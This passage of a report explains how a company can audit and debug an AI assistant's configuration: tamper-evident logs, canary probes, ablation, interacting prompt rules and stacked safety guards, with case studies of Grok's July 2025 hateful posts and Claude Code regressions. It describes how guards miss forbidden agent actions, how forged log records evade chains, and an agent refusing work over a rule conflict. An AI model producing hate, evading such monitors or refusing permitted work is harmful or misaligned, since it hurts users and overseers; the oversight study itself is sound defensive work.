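*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to deposit a digest. A timestamping service signs it with the date and time. A blockchain or a public append-only log, like the one browsers use to check website certificates, makes it visible to everyone. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits. A timestamping service or public log suits parties who have agreed on one in advance, and a blockchain suits those who have no intermediary they all trust. Their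 prototype deposited one digest for every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, which would come to about 46 cents a day for the pharmacy.

The prototype detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history in tests, with no false alarms. This result is expected from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the program had no obvious bugs. All 540 of Akhtyamov's simulated logs also passed verification.

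Lodging digests doesn't help with events that were never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and *Notarized Agents* (2026) likewise notes that an empty log could mean that an agent did nothing or that it acted where nobody was recording. It proposes that the services an agent contacts should issue their own receipts. The pharmacy can already use the provider's bill for a similar check. If the provider charged for 5,600 calls on a day when the log contains 5,580, someone should look for the other 20.

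A chain also can't show whether a record was true when it was written. An intruder who controls the server can write "allowed by input filter" for a message that the filter never received, and the record will fit the chain. Only the records lodged before the break-in remain reliable.

### Checking digests as the software runs

Comparing each server with the approved H every minute would miss an edit made and reversed within that minute. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose checking at every call instead. A registry holds the digest of the approved system prompt, and the software hashes the prompt it is about to use. A mismatch sends an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change. Hashing a few thousand words takes far less time than generating a reply, so the check adds little delay. They didn't test this part of their framework, though, and a harmless change in line endings could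 suspend the agent needlessly. The pharmacy could send customers the fixed referral until someone had reviewed the alert.

If the software hashes the stored modules, it will miss any sentence that other code adds later. The assembled prompt would contain that sentence, but the prompt differs in every chat, so there is no approved digest to compare it with. One solution is to use a dummy chat with a fixed date, customer and order. When the pharmacist approves a configuration, the software assembles the prompt for the dummy chat and stores its digest. Each server can then assemble the same prompt every few minutes and compare its digest with the stored one. An added sentence would change the digest, unless the code added it only for certain customers.

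### Probes for the rented model

Digests can't reveal a change in a model that runs on a provider's computers. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system regularly checks the model's version through the provider's interface. If the version has changed, the system suspends the agent and repeats the tests, and nobody can waive this for agents in the two highest risk tiers. This works only if the provider reports the change. In tests by Simpson and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score rose within a month although the model alias stayed the same.

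Akhtyamov recommends "canary probes", fixed prompts that a company sends to the model at intervals to see whether its behaviour has changed. The pharmacy could send 20 every morning, without its own modules, so that its own edits couldn't cause a change in the replies. The prompts might include dose questions that the model usually declines to answer and order records for it to summarise.

The replies will vary even if nothing has changed. *BioFirewall* reports that identical queries to rented models sometimes returned different verdicts, even with the temperature fixed. The pharmacy therefore has to compare rates. Suppose the model has declined 90% of the dose probes over several months, and a change by the provider then lowers the rate to 80%. The pharmacy would need about 85 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 20 dose probes a day, that takes four or five days. A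 larger change would show up sooner, and a change in how the model handles some other subject might never show up.

### Full logs and private messages

To investigate a complaint properly, the pharmacy needs the exact text the model received and produced. That text may include a customer's name, her prescriptions and a private question. If the pharmacy logs everything, it builds a searchable collection of health records that its engineers can open.

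OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of the log by default. A company can choose to record them in the log itself, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for systems not yet in production. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing them elsewhere, with separate access controls, and logging only a reference. The default protects customers best, but with it the pharmacy could not reconstruct the reply in the complaint.

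Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also stores messages separately, in encrypted form. Its chained records contain digests and a few plain details, such as the time and the tool's name. The software derives a key for each batch from a master key, then a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor who needs 3 events out of 1,000 receives 3 keys and can't work out the others from them. But if a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch.

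Separate storage also lets the pharmacy delete a customer's messages without breaking the chain, since the chain covers only their digests. The pharmacy would have to delete the encrypted text and every backup of it, because anyone with the master key could derive an event's key again after it was destroyed. Alternatively, it could give each event an independent random key and destroy that instead. The pharmacy should also salt each message's digest and delete the salt with the message, so that nobody can later test guesses at a short text such as "Can I take two?" against the digest.

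The pharmacy might keep the messages for 90 days and the chained records for several years. Narayanan and Nagaraj mention seven years as a typical period for banks' capital models. After 90 days, the staff could still find out which rules had applied to a complaint, but they couldn't rerun the conversation. For a serious complaint, they should set the relevant messages aside within that time.

### From a complaint to a rule

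Suppose the pharmacist notices that the assistant has begun telling customers how long their tablets should last. Saying "Your 20 tablets should last ten days" amounts to giving a dose of two a day. The medicines rule, which no one has edited for months, forbids this.

To find when the behaviour began, an engineer has a grader search the stored replies and counts the results by manifest as well as by date, because two manifests may have been live on the same day. Such sentences appear in none of the 1,400 replies about quantities under the earlier manifest, but in about 1 in 40 under the current one. The first example found may not be the first that occurred. But with 100 replies about quantities a day, there is only an 8% chance of a day passing without an example, so the behaviour probably began within a day or so of the first one found.

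The engineer compares the two manifests and finds three differences. The tone rule went from version 5 to version 6, which added "Anticipate the customer's next question." The order-lookup description went from version 4 to version 5, and the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The engineer also checks for changes outside the manifests: the model name in the provider's responses, the probe results, the tool's code and the questions customers were asking. A new product that comes in boxes of 20 could have caused the behaviour without any change to the rules.

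To replay the failures, the engineer takes 20 chats in which the fault occurred and sends the model each recorded prompt ten times with the recorded settings. The software must supply the stored tool results instead of running the tools again, because the orders may have arrived since then, and a tool that cancels orders would cancel them a second time. The fault should appear far more often than 1 in 40, because these conversations triggered it before.

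**Removing or reversing one part at a time** is called ablation. The engineer first needs to know which edit caused the fault, so it makes sense to restore each part to its earlier version. Deleting the tone rule would test a configuration that no customer ever used. If an old version has the same effect as the new one, the engineer can then delete that part line by line.

If the earlier configuration does not produce the fault, the engineer adds only the suspected edit to it and checks whether the fault returns.

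Invented results might look like this:

| Configuration | Replies that say how long the tablets should last, out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| As recorded | 62 |
| Tone rule back to version 5 | 4 |
| Order-lookup description back to version 4 | 57 |
| Temperature back to 0.3 | 66 |
| All three back | 3 |
| All three back, then only tone rule version 6 restored | 59 |

When configurations each produce around 60 replies of this kind, differences of up to about 18 could easily be chance, so neither the tool description nor the temperature had a clear effect. The new tone rule is responsible, apparently because the model treats "How long will these last?" as the customer's next question. Results are often harder to interpret than this, because two edits may cause a fault only in combination, and reversing either one then seems to fix it.

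The engineer should then release the older tone rule to customers and search the replies they receive for another week, because a fix that works on 20 replayed chats could fail on the next thousand.

### Why a replay may differ

Akhtyamov distinguishes between using a log to audit configuration changes and using it to reproduce behaviour. Digests and a hash chain can provide an auditable account of every change, but reproducing behaviour also depends on the provider's model, the sampling settings, the tools' results and the state of any document search. His design calls for fixing the model by digest, but he concedes that this covers only a company's own changes, not its provider's.

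The pharmacy can store tool results and retrieved documents, and it can request a dated model version. It can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn, and it may not know about changes to the text the provider adds to each request. Some variation in the output remains even when everything else is the same and the temperature is zero, because small rounding differences between runs can change a close choice between two words.

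Replaying one turn at a time, with the recorded conversation up to that point, is better than starting again from the first message. In a full replay, one changed word early on can change the rest of the conversation. If the replayed assistant asks a question that the original didn't ask, the customer's recorded next message will make no sense as a reply.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the fault is therefore weak evidence. If the fault appeared in 1 of 40 live replies, then at that rate it has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 20 replays. If it doesn't appear in 1,000 replays, the engineer should suspect that something missing from the log contributed to it.

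### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after the unauthorised edit about South Africa, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, sometimes without prompting. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added outdated instructions to what Grok received. The update was to an "upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the part that answers users. xAI noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot on X, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. If "morning" also meant Pacific time, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed the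 problem.

xAI wrote that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the language responsible, and it blamed three passages. Willison (2025) reprinted them with its account of their effects:

- Grok was to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people.
- It was to pick up a post's tone, context and language and match them in its reply.
- It was to answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

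xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The second passage seems harmless on a first reading, and would be in most conversations. Under a post full of abuse, it is an instruction to match the abuse.

The explanation is plausible, but xAI didn't report how many replies it tested, how often the hateful ones appeared with and without each line, or whether they came back when it restored the lines. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, gave a vaguer account on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

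The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the apology "a flimsy excuse" and said the root of the problem was Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model. It noted that the revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them with evidence, and to assume that the media are biased. An ablation can show that the replies stop when a line is removed, but it couldn't settle that argument, because another model might have received the same line and never mentioned Hitler. Testing xAI's claim that the fault lay outside the underlying model would require running the same prompt on other models.

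The fault entered through code, so a record of prompt files isn't enough. If xAI had hashed only Grok's approved prompt file, the hash would presumably not have changed during the 16 hours. A check on an assembled dummy conversation could have raised an alarm within minutes of the update. Users couldn't have found the problem by reading the published prompts, because the prompts' published history lacked a line that xAI blamed. xAI said that it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new prompt.

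### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Grok's replies were so extreme that xAI could see the fault within hours. The faults in Claude Code were much milder and took weeks to find. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026 and eventually traced them to three changes.

| Change | Live | Models affected | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
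| Older reasoning deleted at every turn after a long break | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

Anthropic made the first change because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic displayed an explanation of the change in the program and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the medium default. After more complaints, it made high the default again.

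The second change contained the bug that kept deleting the agent's reasoning. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, which a short test would never include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

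The bug also led to a seemingly unrelated complaint that users' allowances ran out faster than they expected. Anthropic believes this happened because each deletion changed the start of the conversation, so its servers could no longer reuse work stored from the previous turn.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released it after several weeks of internal testing in which no evaluation scores fell. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus models that led Anthropic to remove the limits.

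This is better evidence than xAI offered, but it is still limited. Anthropic didn't report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary, and a team that runs more evaluations is more likely to see one score fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both Opus models dropped on the same evaluation. Anthropic also wrote that the limits caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the 3% drop may not be due to those two sentences alone. Removing them had little downside, and waiting for firmer evidence would have left users with a worse tool if the suspicion was right.

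The timing of the faults partly explains the slow diagnosis. From 26 March to 7 April, two faults were active at once, and reversing one left many of the same users with the other. After 10 April there was no known fault for about six days, and then a new one began that had different causes and affected an additional model. At first, neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations could reproduce what users described.

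The first change altered a setting, the second altered what the software kept of the conversation, and only the third altered the text of a prompt. A log of prompt versions alone would have recorded none of these changes before 16 April. If the log had also included each session's reasoning effort and assembled prompt, an engineer could have compared complaints from sessions with and without a long break, then opened one of the prompts and seen that the earlier reasoning was gone.

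Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. These controls should catch another instruction like the length limit. Anthropic is also improving its automated code review to catch bugs like the one in the second change. Opus 4.7 found that bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic didn't report how often Opus 4.7 flags bugs in correct code.

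## Why checking each part does not check the whole

Anthropic has promised to keep testing the effect of individual lines in Claude Code's system prompt, but testing one line at a time can miss a fault caused by two lines in combination. Suppose replies about some of the pharmacy's painkillers must include a warning about alcohol. The marketing manager proposes limiting replies to 60 words. In the same week, the chief pharmacist proposes lengthening the warning to 45 words. Each tests their own edit against the live configuration, both edits pass, and an engineer releases them together. The table shows how many of the replies that need the warning omit it.

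| | Current warning | Longer warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No brevity rule | 2% | 2% |
| Brevity rule | 3% | 14% |

With both edits live, the warning leaves only 15 words for the answer, and the model often drops the warning to make room.

### Interaction effects

An interaction effect is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects of two changes do not add up to. If f is the omission rate, A the brevity rule and B the longer warning, the interaction is

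f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

Here that is 14 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 11 percentage points. The last term adds back the starting rate once, because subtracting f(A) and f(B) removes it twice. Alone, the brevity rule adds 1 point and the longer warning adds nothing, so adding their separate effects to the starting 2% predicts 3%, and the other 11 points come from using the two changes together.

The size of the interaction depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or ratios. Suppose two edits each double a 2% rate on their own and together raise it to 8%. Adding their separate effects would predict 6%, so the interaction is 2 percentage points. Measured as ratios, there is no interaction, because each edit doubles the rate whether or not the other is present. Percentage points suit the pharmacy, which cares how many customers miss the warning.

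Measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of one edit takes more replies, because an interaction combines four uncertain rates instead of two. When the rates are similar, it takes about four times as many replies in total. With 200 replies in each cell of the table, the 95% interval for the 11-point interaction runs from about 5 to 17 points.

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, measured how parts of a prompt combine in a real model. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which way each of 61 letter Es on an eye chart faced. The full prompt contained a rule for working out the direction, a block restricting written reasoning before the answer, and some surrounding structure.

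| Prompt | Letters classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Full prompt | 98.6% |
| Full prompt without the direction rule | 50.1% |
| Minimal prompt | 74.8% |

Without the rule, the remaining structure gave worse results than a minimal prompt. Accuracy was close to 100% with the rule, so the structure can have done almost no harm there. The block on written reasoning made no measurable difference when the rule was present, but without the rule, removing the block lowered accuracy on one chart and raised it on another. Testing the block only in the full prompt would have missed these effects.

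The task was artificial, and the researchers used one model. On a second task, judging the orientation of breast X-rays, the direction rule improved accuracy by 14.1 points (interval −3.1 to 29.7). This result fell short of the threshold they had set in advance, so even the strongest part's effect didn't clearly carry over.

Parts can also weaken each other's effects. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), a task description made simulated speakers rebut each other more often, and a set of source documents made them cite more evidence. The two worked well together, but combining them with a memory of the conversation produced only moderate gains.

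### When removing one line changes nothing

Ablation, or removing one part at a time, fails when either of two parts can cause the fault alone. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends an expensive brand in 30% of its replies about painkillers. The tone rule includes "Mention our premium range where relevant", and the description of a product-search tool includes "Show premium products first".

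| Configuration | Replies that recommend the expensive brand |
| --- | --- |
| Both lines present | 30% |
| Tone line removed | 30% |
| Tool line removed | 30% |
| Both lines removed | 2% |

An engineer who removed only one line at a time would conclude that neither line was responsible and might blame the model. The interaction is 30 − 30 − 30 + 2 = −28 points, because the second line adds nothing when the first is already present.

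Researchers still use single removals to decide which part of a prompt matters most. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether models can name the part of a prompt that most affects their answer, and treats the part whose removal changes the most answers as the correct one. In one example, a sum about workers assembling a puzzle, removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed none of five answers, while removing an instruction to convert the units changed all five. Four of those answers became 60, and the fifth became 30, which the paper attributes to the instruction to report a smaller number. That instruction had no measured effect when removed alone, but it apparently affected an answer once the other instruction was gone. The example is only illustrative, because each removal was tested on just five answers.

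A part of a prompt can change from harmful to helpful as other parts are added. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) built up a seven-part prompt for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. Adding two of the parts to the first four lowered accuracy, but removing either one from the finished prompt also lowered it.

The pharmacy's engineer should therefore test each suspected edit twice, removing it from the faulty configuration to see whether the fault depends on it, and adding it to a clean configuration to see whether it causes the fault by itself. For five edits this takes 12 configurations, including the faulty and clean ones, instead of the 32 possible combinations. These tests can still miss a cause. If any two of three edits were enough to cause a fault, removing one would leave the other two in place, and adding one wouldn't be enough, so neither test would identify any of them.

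### Conflicting instructions, length and order

Despite these examples, the largest experiment here found that long prompts with many rules are not bound to fail. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code on two software projects. The instructions included one easily checked rule, to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file, the rule's position, the number of files and the presence of a contradictory rule.

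| Change | Functions that followed the rule |
| --- | --- |
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule at the top, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way down, or at the bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two plus files for particular folders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| No contradictory rule, or one in a second file | 63.7%, 64.1% |

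None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and neither were the interactions he tested (length with position, length with number of files, and contradiction with position). The evidence that length and contradiction had little effect is fairly strong. For position and number of files, he could rule out effects of more than about 6 points but not smaller ones.

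In the contradiction test, the second file forbade comments of this kind inside functions, so every function that obeyed one rule broke the other. The contradiction did not visibly reduce compliance with the rule McMillan was measuring, but the agent broke the opposite rule in about 64% of functions. If two of the pharmacy's rules conflicted, a test of one could show no change while the model ignored the other.

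The experiment also used a single trivial rule among mostly unrelated instructions. By contrast, the pharmacy's alcohol warning uses up some of the 60 words its brevity rule allows. McMillan's results are a good reason not to blame a failure on the prompt's length or order without a test, but they provide little evidence about rules whose content conflicts.

The type of task mattered much more. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built a new page and 45.1% when it modified an existing one. The odds of following the rule also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. McMillan hadn't planned to test for this trend but noticed it during the analysis, and its shape varied between tasks. The trend is still a reason for the pharmacy to test the tenth message of a chat as well as the first.

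### Guards in series

Each added guard is another chance to block a harmless request. If five guards each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, a harmless request gets past all five with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The guards block the other 4.9%, which would be about 122 of the pharmacy's 2,500 daily chats if each chat contained one harmless request. If all five wrongly flagged the same requests, they would block only 1%.

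The 1% rate is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on requests about legal practice. LlamaGuard 2 wrongly flagged an average of 89.6% of harmless requests, LlamaGuard 4 flagged 63.0%, and the original LlamaGuard flagged none. A guard that never blocked anything would also have a false-alarm rate of zero, so a zero rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

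The same arithmetic applies to graders that check a text one after another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that three graders, each 85% accurate, have a 39% chance of making at least one error between them. None of the studies it reviewed had measured this.

Correlated errors reduce false alarms but make misses worse. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful replies. If their misses are independent, both miss the same reply 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If p is each guard's miss rate and r the correlation between their misses, the joint rate is

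p² + r × p(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. This is more than five times the 1% the pharmacy would get by multiplying the two test results.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a correlation of about that size in real guards. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a company's database. One guard was a set of 174 text patterns written as code, and the others were language models acting as judges.

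| Pair of guards | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent guards, n:

n = ln(P) / ln(g),

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate rates. For the two language models, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The second model therefore added about a third of what an independent guard would have added. Using judges from different companies helped little, and a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek also came to about 1.3. A language model combined with the text patterns came to about 2.

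A guard's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other guards. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the code guard's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed. For the pharmacy, a second language model with the same dosage policy may add little to the output filter. A code check for a number followed by "tablets" might add more, even though it would miss many more replies on its own.

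A weak guard is still weak even if its errors are independent of the other guards' errors. On cases about cloud services and login credentials, the original patterns missed 52.9% of the actions they should have stopped. On a set of risky commands from another team, every guard missed most cases, and the errors of the patterns and the models overlapped noticeably. Nobody in the experiment adjusted the actions to get past the guards, so a determined person could do more damage than the figures suggest.

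The results also depend on whether referring an action to a human counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice. At the pharmacy, an output filter that refers a draft to a pharmacist at 3 a.m. protects the customer only if the software holds the draft until somebody reads it.

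Guards can also interfere with each other or with the prompt. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that applied four defences to an agent's stored memories. When the defences were wrapped around one another, one of them could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the software crashed, and they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. If the chief pharmacist's longer warning included a maximum number of tablets, the output filter might classify it as dosage advice and replace the whole reply. Testing the warning without the filter, or the filter on old replies, wouldn't reveal this.

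### "No free lunch" in 2025

Even a single guard involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial filters, small classifiers and language models using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as false alarms or misses increase. Azure's filter scored 1.000 on harmless requests that looked harmful, but 0.010 on one set of harmful requests.

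They also gave the same language models longer instructions. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Instructions to the guard | Harmful requests (SAGE) | Harmless requests that look harmful (PHTest) | Average time on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.58 seconds |
| Detailed | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.42 seconds |
| Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.983 | 0.821 | 1.84 seconds |

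The last row shows the trade-off in the paper's title. The middle row shows most of the gain on harmful requests with almost no loss on harmless ones, so the researchers' claim that every gain brings a measurable loss is too strong for their data. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose products were among those they rated well. They tested each guard alone, so their scores can't be used to predict how several would perform in series.

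### The model as another layer

The model also interacts with the rules. In the formula above, A can be a rule and B a change of model. If the rule prevents a fault in the old model and the new model doesn't have the fault, the interaction cancels the rule's benefit, even though the rule's text and digest stay the same.

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) looked for rules of this kind in his own records. For six weeks he used AI agents to manage job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. He logged 118 failures and often added a written rule or code check in response. He then recreated five past failures, with and without the fix, running each version three times on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

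| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleted unsaved notes | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

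Of the original failures, only the outdated counts recurred, but this is weak evidence that the other fixes are obsolete. Three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. A written ban on the dash stayed in place in both conditions, and no run tried the command that had deleted the notes. Only the reversed-decision case both removed a written rule and gave the model a chance to repeat the mistake. The original failures had also occurred with other models, including versions of Claude Opus, so the comparison isn't simply between older and newer versions of one model.

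Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tried two of the cases on older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 drafts, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated badly in 2 of 3 runs both with and without the rule about time estimates. Some rules may therefore never have worked, and an upgrade would be a good time to test them.

The fifth case failed because another rule told the agent to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The agent read the computer's current date, concluded that the old deadlines in the test files were close, and refused the task in all six runs. Nobody had edited either rule, and they conflicted only because of the date.

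Changing the model inside a guard can alter the guard's behaviour just as much. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 4 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but wrongly blocked 76. The version wasn't the only cause, because an earlier collection recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had missed 38 and wrongly blocked 6. Yang's software delivered the cases differently in the two collections, which may explain some of the gap.

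An alias can hide a change of model. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 through an alias, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each response showed the switch. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their spacecraft test after about a month, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. A prompt written in March to correct those errors would have had few left to correct in April and might only have added new ones.

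### Small rules and whole-system tests

The argument for small rules with separate owners is that a person can understand one rule and take responsibility for it. Hu and colleagues point out that comparing two whole prompts usually can't show which component made the difference, or whether another was redundant. If the pharmacy tested only whole configurations, it would learn that 14% of replies omitted the alcohol warning, but not which edit to reverse or whom to ask about the warning's wording.

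Customers deal only with the whole system. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe agents that each pass their own tests but together produce an unintended result, because no agent's tests covered the behaviour of the others. The pharmacy's records would show two sensible edits, each with an owner, a reason and a passed test, but no one would be responsible for the missing warnings.

The disagreement is about how common strong interactions are, and nobody has a good estimate. McMillan found no strong interactions among features such as length and position, while Hu and colleagues found a large one between a rule and the structure around it. Akhtyamov changed only one check at a time in a simulated gate, so that experiment can't show whether checks interact. None of these experiments used a company's live prompt.

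Since one strong interaction can injure someone, the whole configuration should have to pass before release, whatever the results for its parts. Separate rules are still worth keeping because they let staff find and reverse the cause when the whole fails. The pharmacy also needs one person responsible for the combination. If the chief pharmacist signs the manifest's digest, she should have the test results for that exact manifest when she signs, not the results for its parts.

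### Partial remedies

Tests of the whole manifest would have caught the missing warning if they had included questions about those painkillers. The simplest way to test the whole manifest is to release edits one at a time. With the brevity rule already live, a test of the longer warning would compare 14% with 3%, and 200 replies to each version would almost certainly show the difference. If both edits have to go out together, the pharmacy should test the combined manifest and test the edits separately only to explain a failure.

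Retesting only the parts that an edit could affect would require fewer tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj do something similar by mapping which agents depend on which. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the 6 agents that depended on it, directly or through others, and left 10 running. This approach suits agents that pass work along in one direction. The modules of a prompt have no such order, because the model receives them together and any one may change the effect of another.

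**Pairwise designs** help when a product switches modules on and off, perhaps by country or type of customer. Twenty optional modules have 1,048,576 on-off combinations, and testing each combination with 200 replies would take about 210 million replies. Eight well-chosen configurations are enough to test all 190 pairs of modules with both on, both off, and each on without the other.

The first of the eight configurations has all 20 modules off. Each module is on in exactly four of the other seven, and no two modules have the same set of four. There are 35 such sets, enough for 20 modules. Any two sets of four chosen from seven share at least one configuration, so every pair of modules is on together somewhere. Because the sets differ, each module in a pair is also on somewhere without the other.

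Testing eight configurations with 200 replies each takes 1,600 replies, which the pharmacy could manage. In a configuration with both the brevity rule and the longer warning on, about 28 of 200 relevant replies would omit the warning, unless a third module hid the fault. The design can still miss faults that depend on three modules. It also can't be used to identify which pair caused a failure, because each configuration after the first has many modules on.

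Having fewer rules reduces the number of combinations. Going from 20 optional modules to 15 cuts the number of pairs from 190 to 105. But rules tend to pile up unless someone removes them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He later cut it by 32% in one day, and it then grew by 27% in three weeks.

He recommends retesting each rule after a model upgrade. His 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55. He proposes that software replay the original task without the rule and archive any written rule that no longer changes the outcome. This method also removes one part at a time, so it has the same weakness. If two rules each prevent the same fault, both will look useless, and archiving both will bring the fault back. The pharmacy should retire one rule at a time and repeat the tests before retiring the next.

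Moving exact rules into code keeps other instructions from interfering with them. The pharmacy's software can identify which products need the alcohol warning and add the approved text after the model has written its answer, so a brevity rule in the prompt can't remove it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

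Simpson and colleagues go further with their company's rule engine, in which a language model drafts legal rules as code and a separate program applies them. The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 of their test scenarios. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program always applies the rules as written, including any the model got wrong. But a specialist can review the written rules once and correct them, which is harder to do with a model's varying answers.

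Code can also match text too literally. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guards blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a real command written in a slightly different form. The medicines rule can't move entirely into code, because customers and models can express a dose in too many ways to list. Even the automatic alcohol warning needs testing with the rest of the configuration, since the model might write "A glass of wine is fine" directly above it.

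## What an outside auditor can verify

The pharmacy's own staff can open every file and rerun any test. A regulator investigating a complaint sees only what the pharmacy hands over, and the pharmacy may prefer to hand over a better rule than the one it used. When it answers, "Our approved medicines rule was in force and produced that reply", it is making four claims:

- This text existed on that date.
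- Someone with the authority to approve it did so.
- It was live for this customer's request.
- It caused the behaviour she complains about.

The claims need different evidence, and each can be true while the next is false. In May 2025, for example, xAI had an approved prompt for Grok while the bot was running an unauthorised one.

| Evidence | Existed by a date | Approved | Live for this request | Caused the behaviour |
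| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published text | Yes, if an outsider dated the copy | No | No | Only if outsiders can test it on the same model |
| Signed manifest | Only with an outside timestamp | Someone with the approver's key signed it | No | No |
| Access to logs | Yes, if the company lodged digests elsewhere | Yes, if the approval records are honest | Yes, if the log is honest | Supplies the material for a replay |
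| Hardware attestation | Only with an outside timestamp | Only if the approver signed the manifest it refers to | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No |
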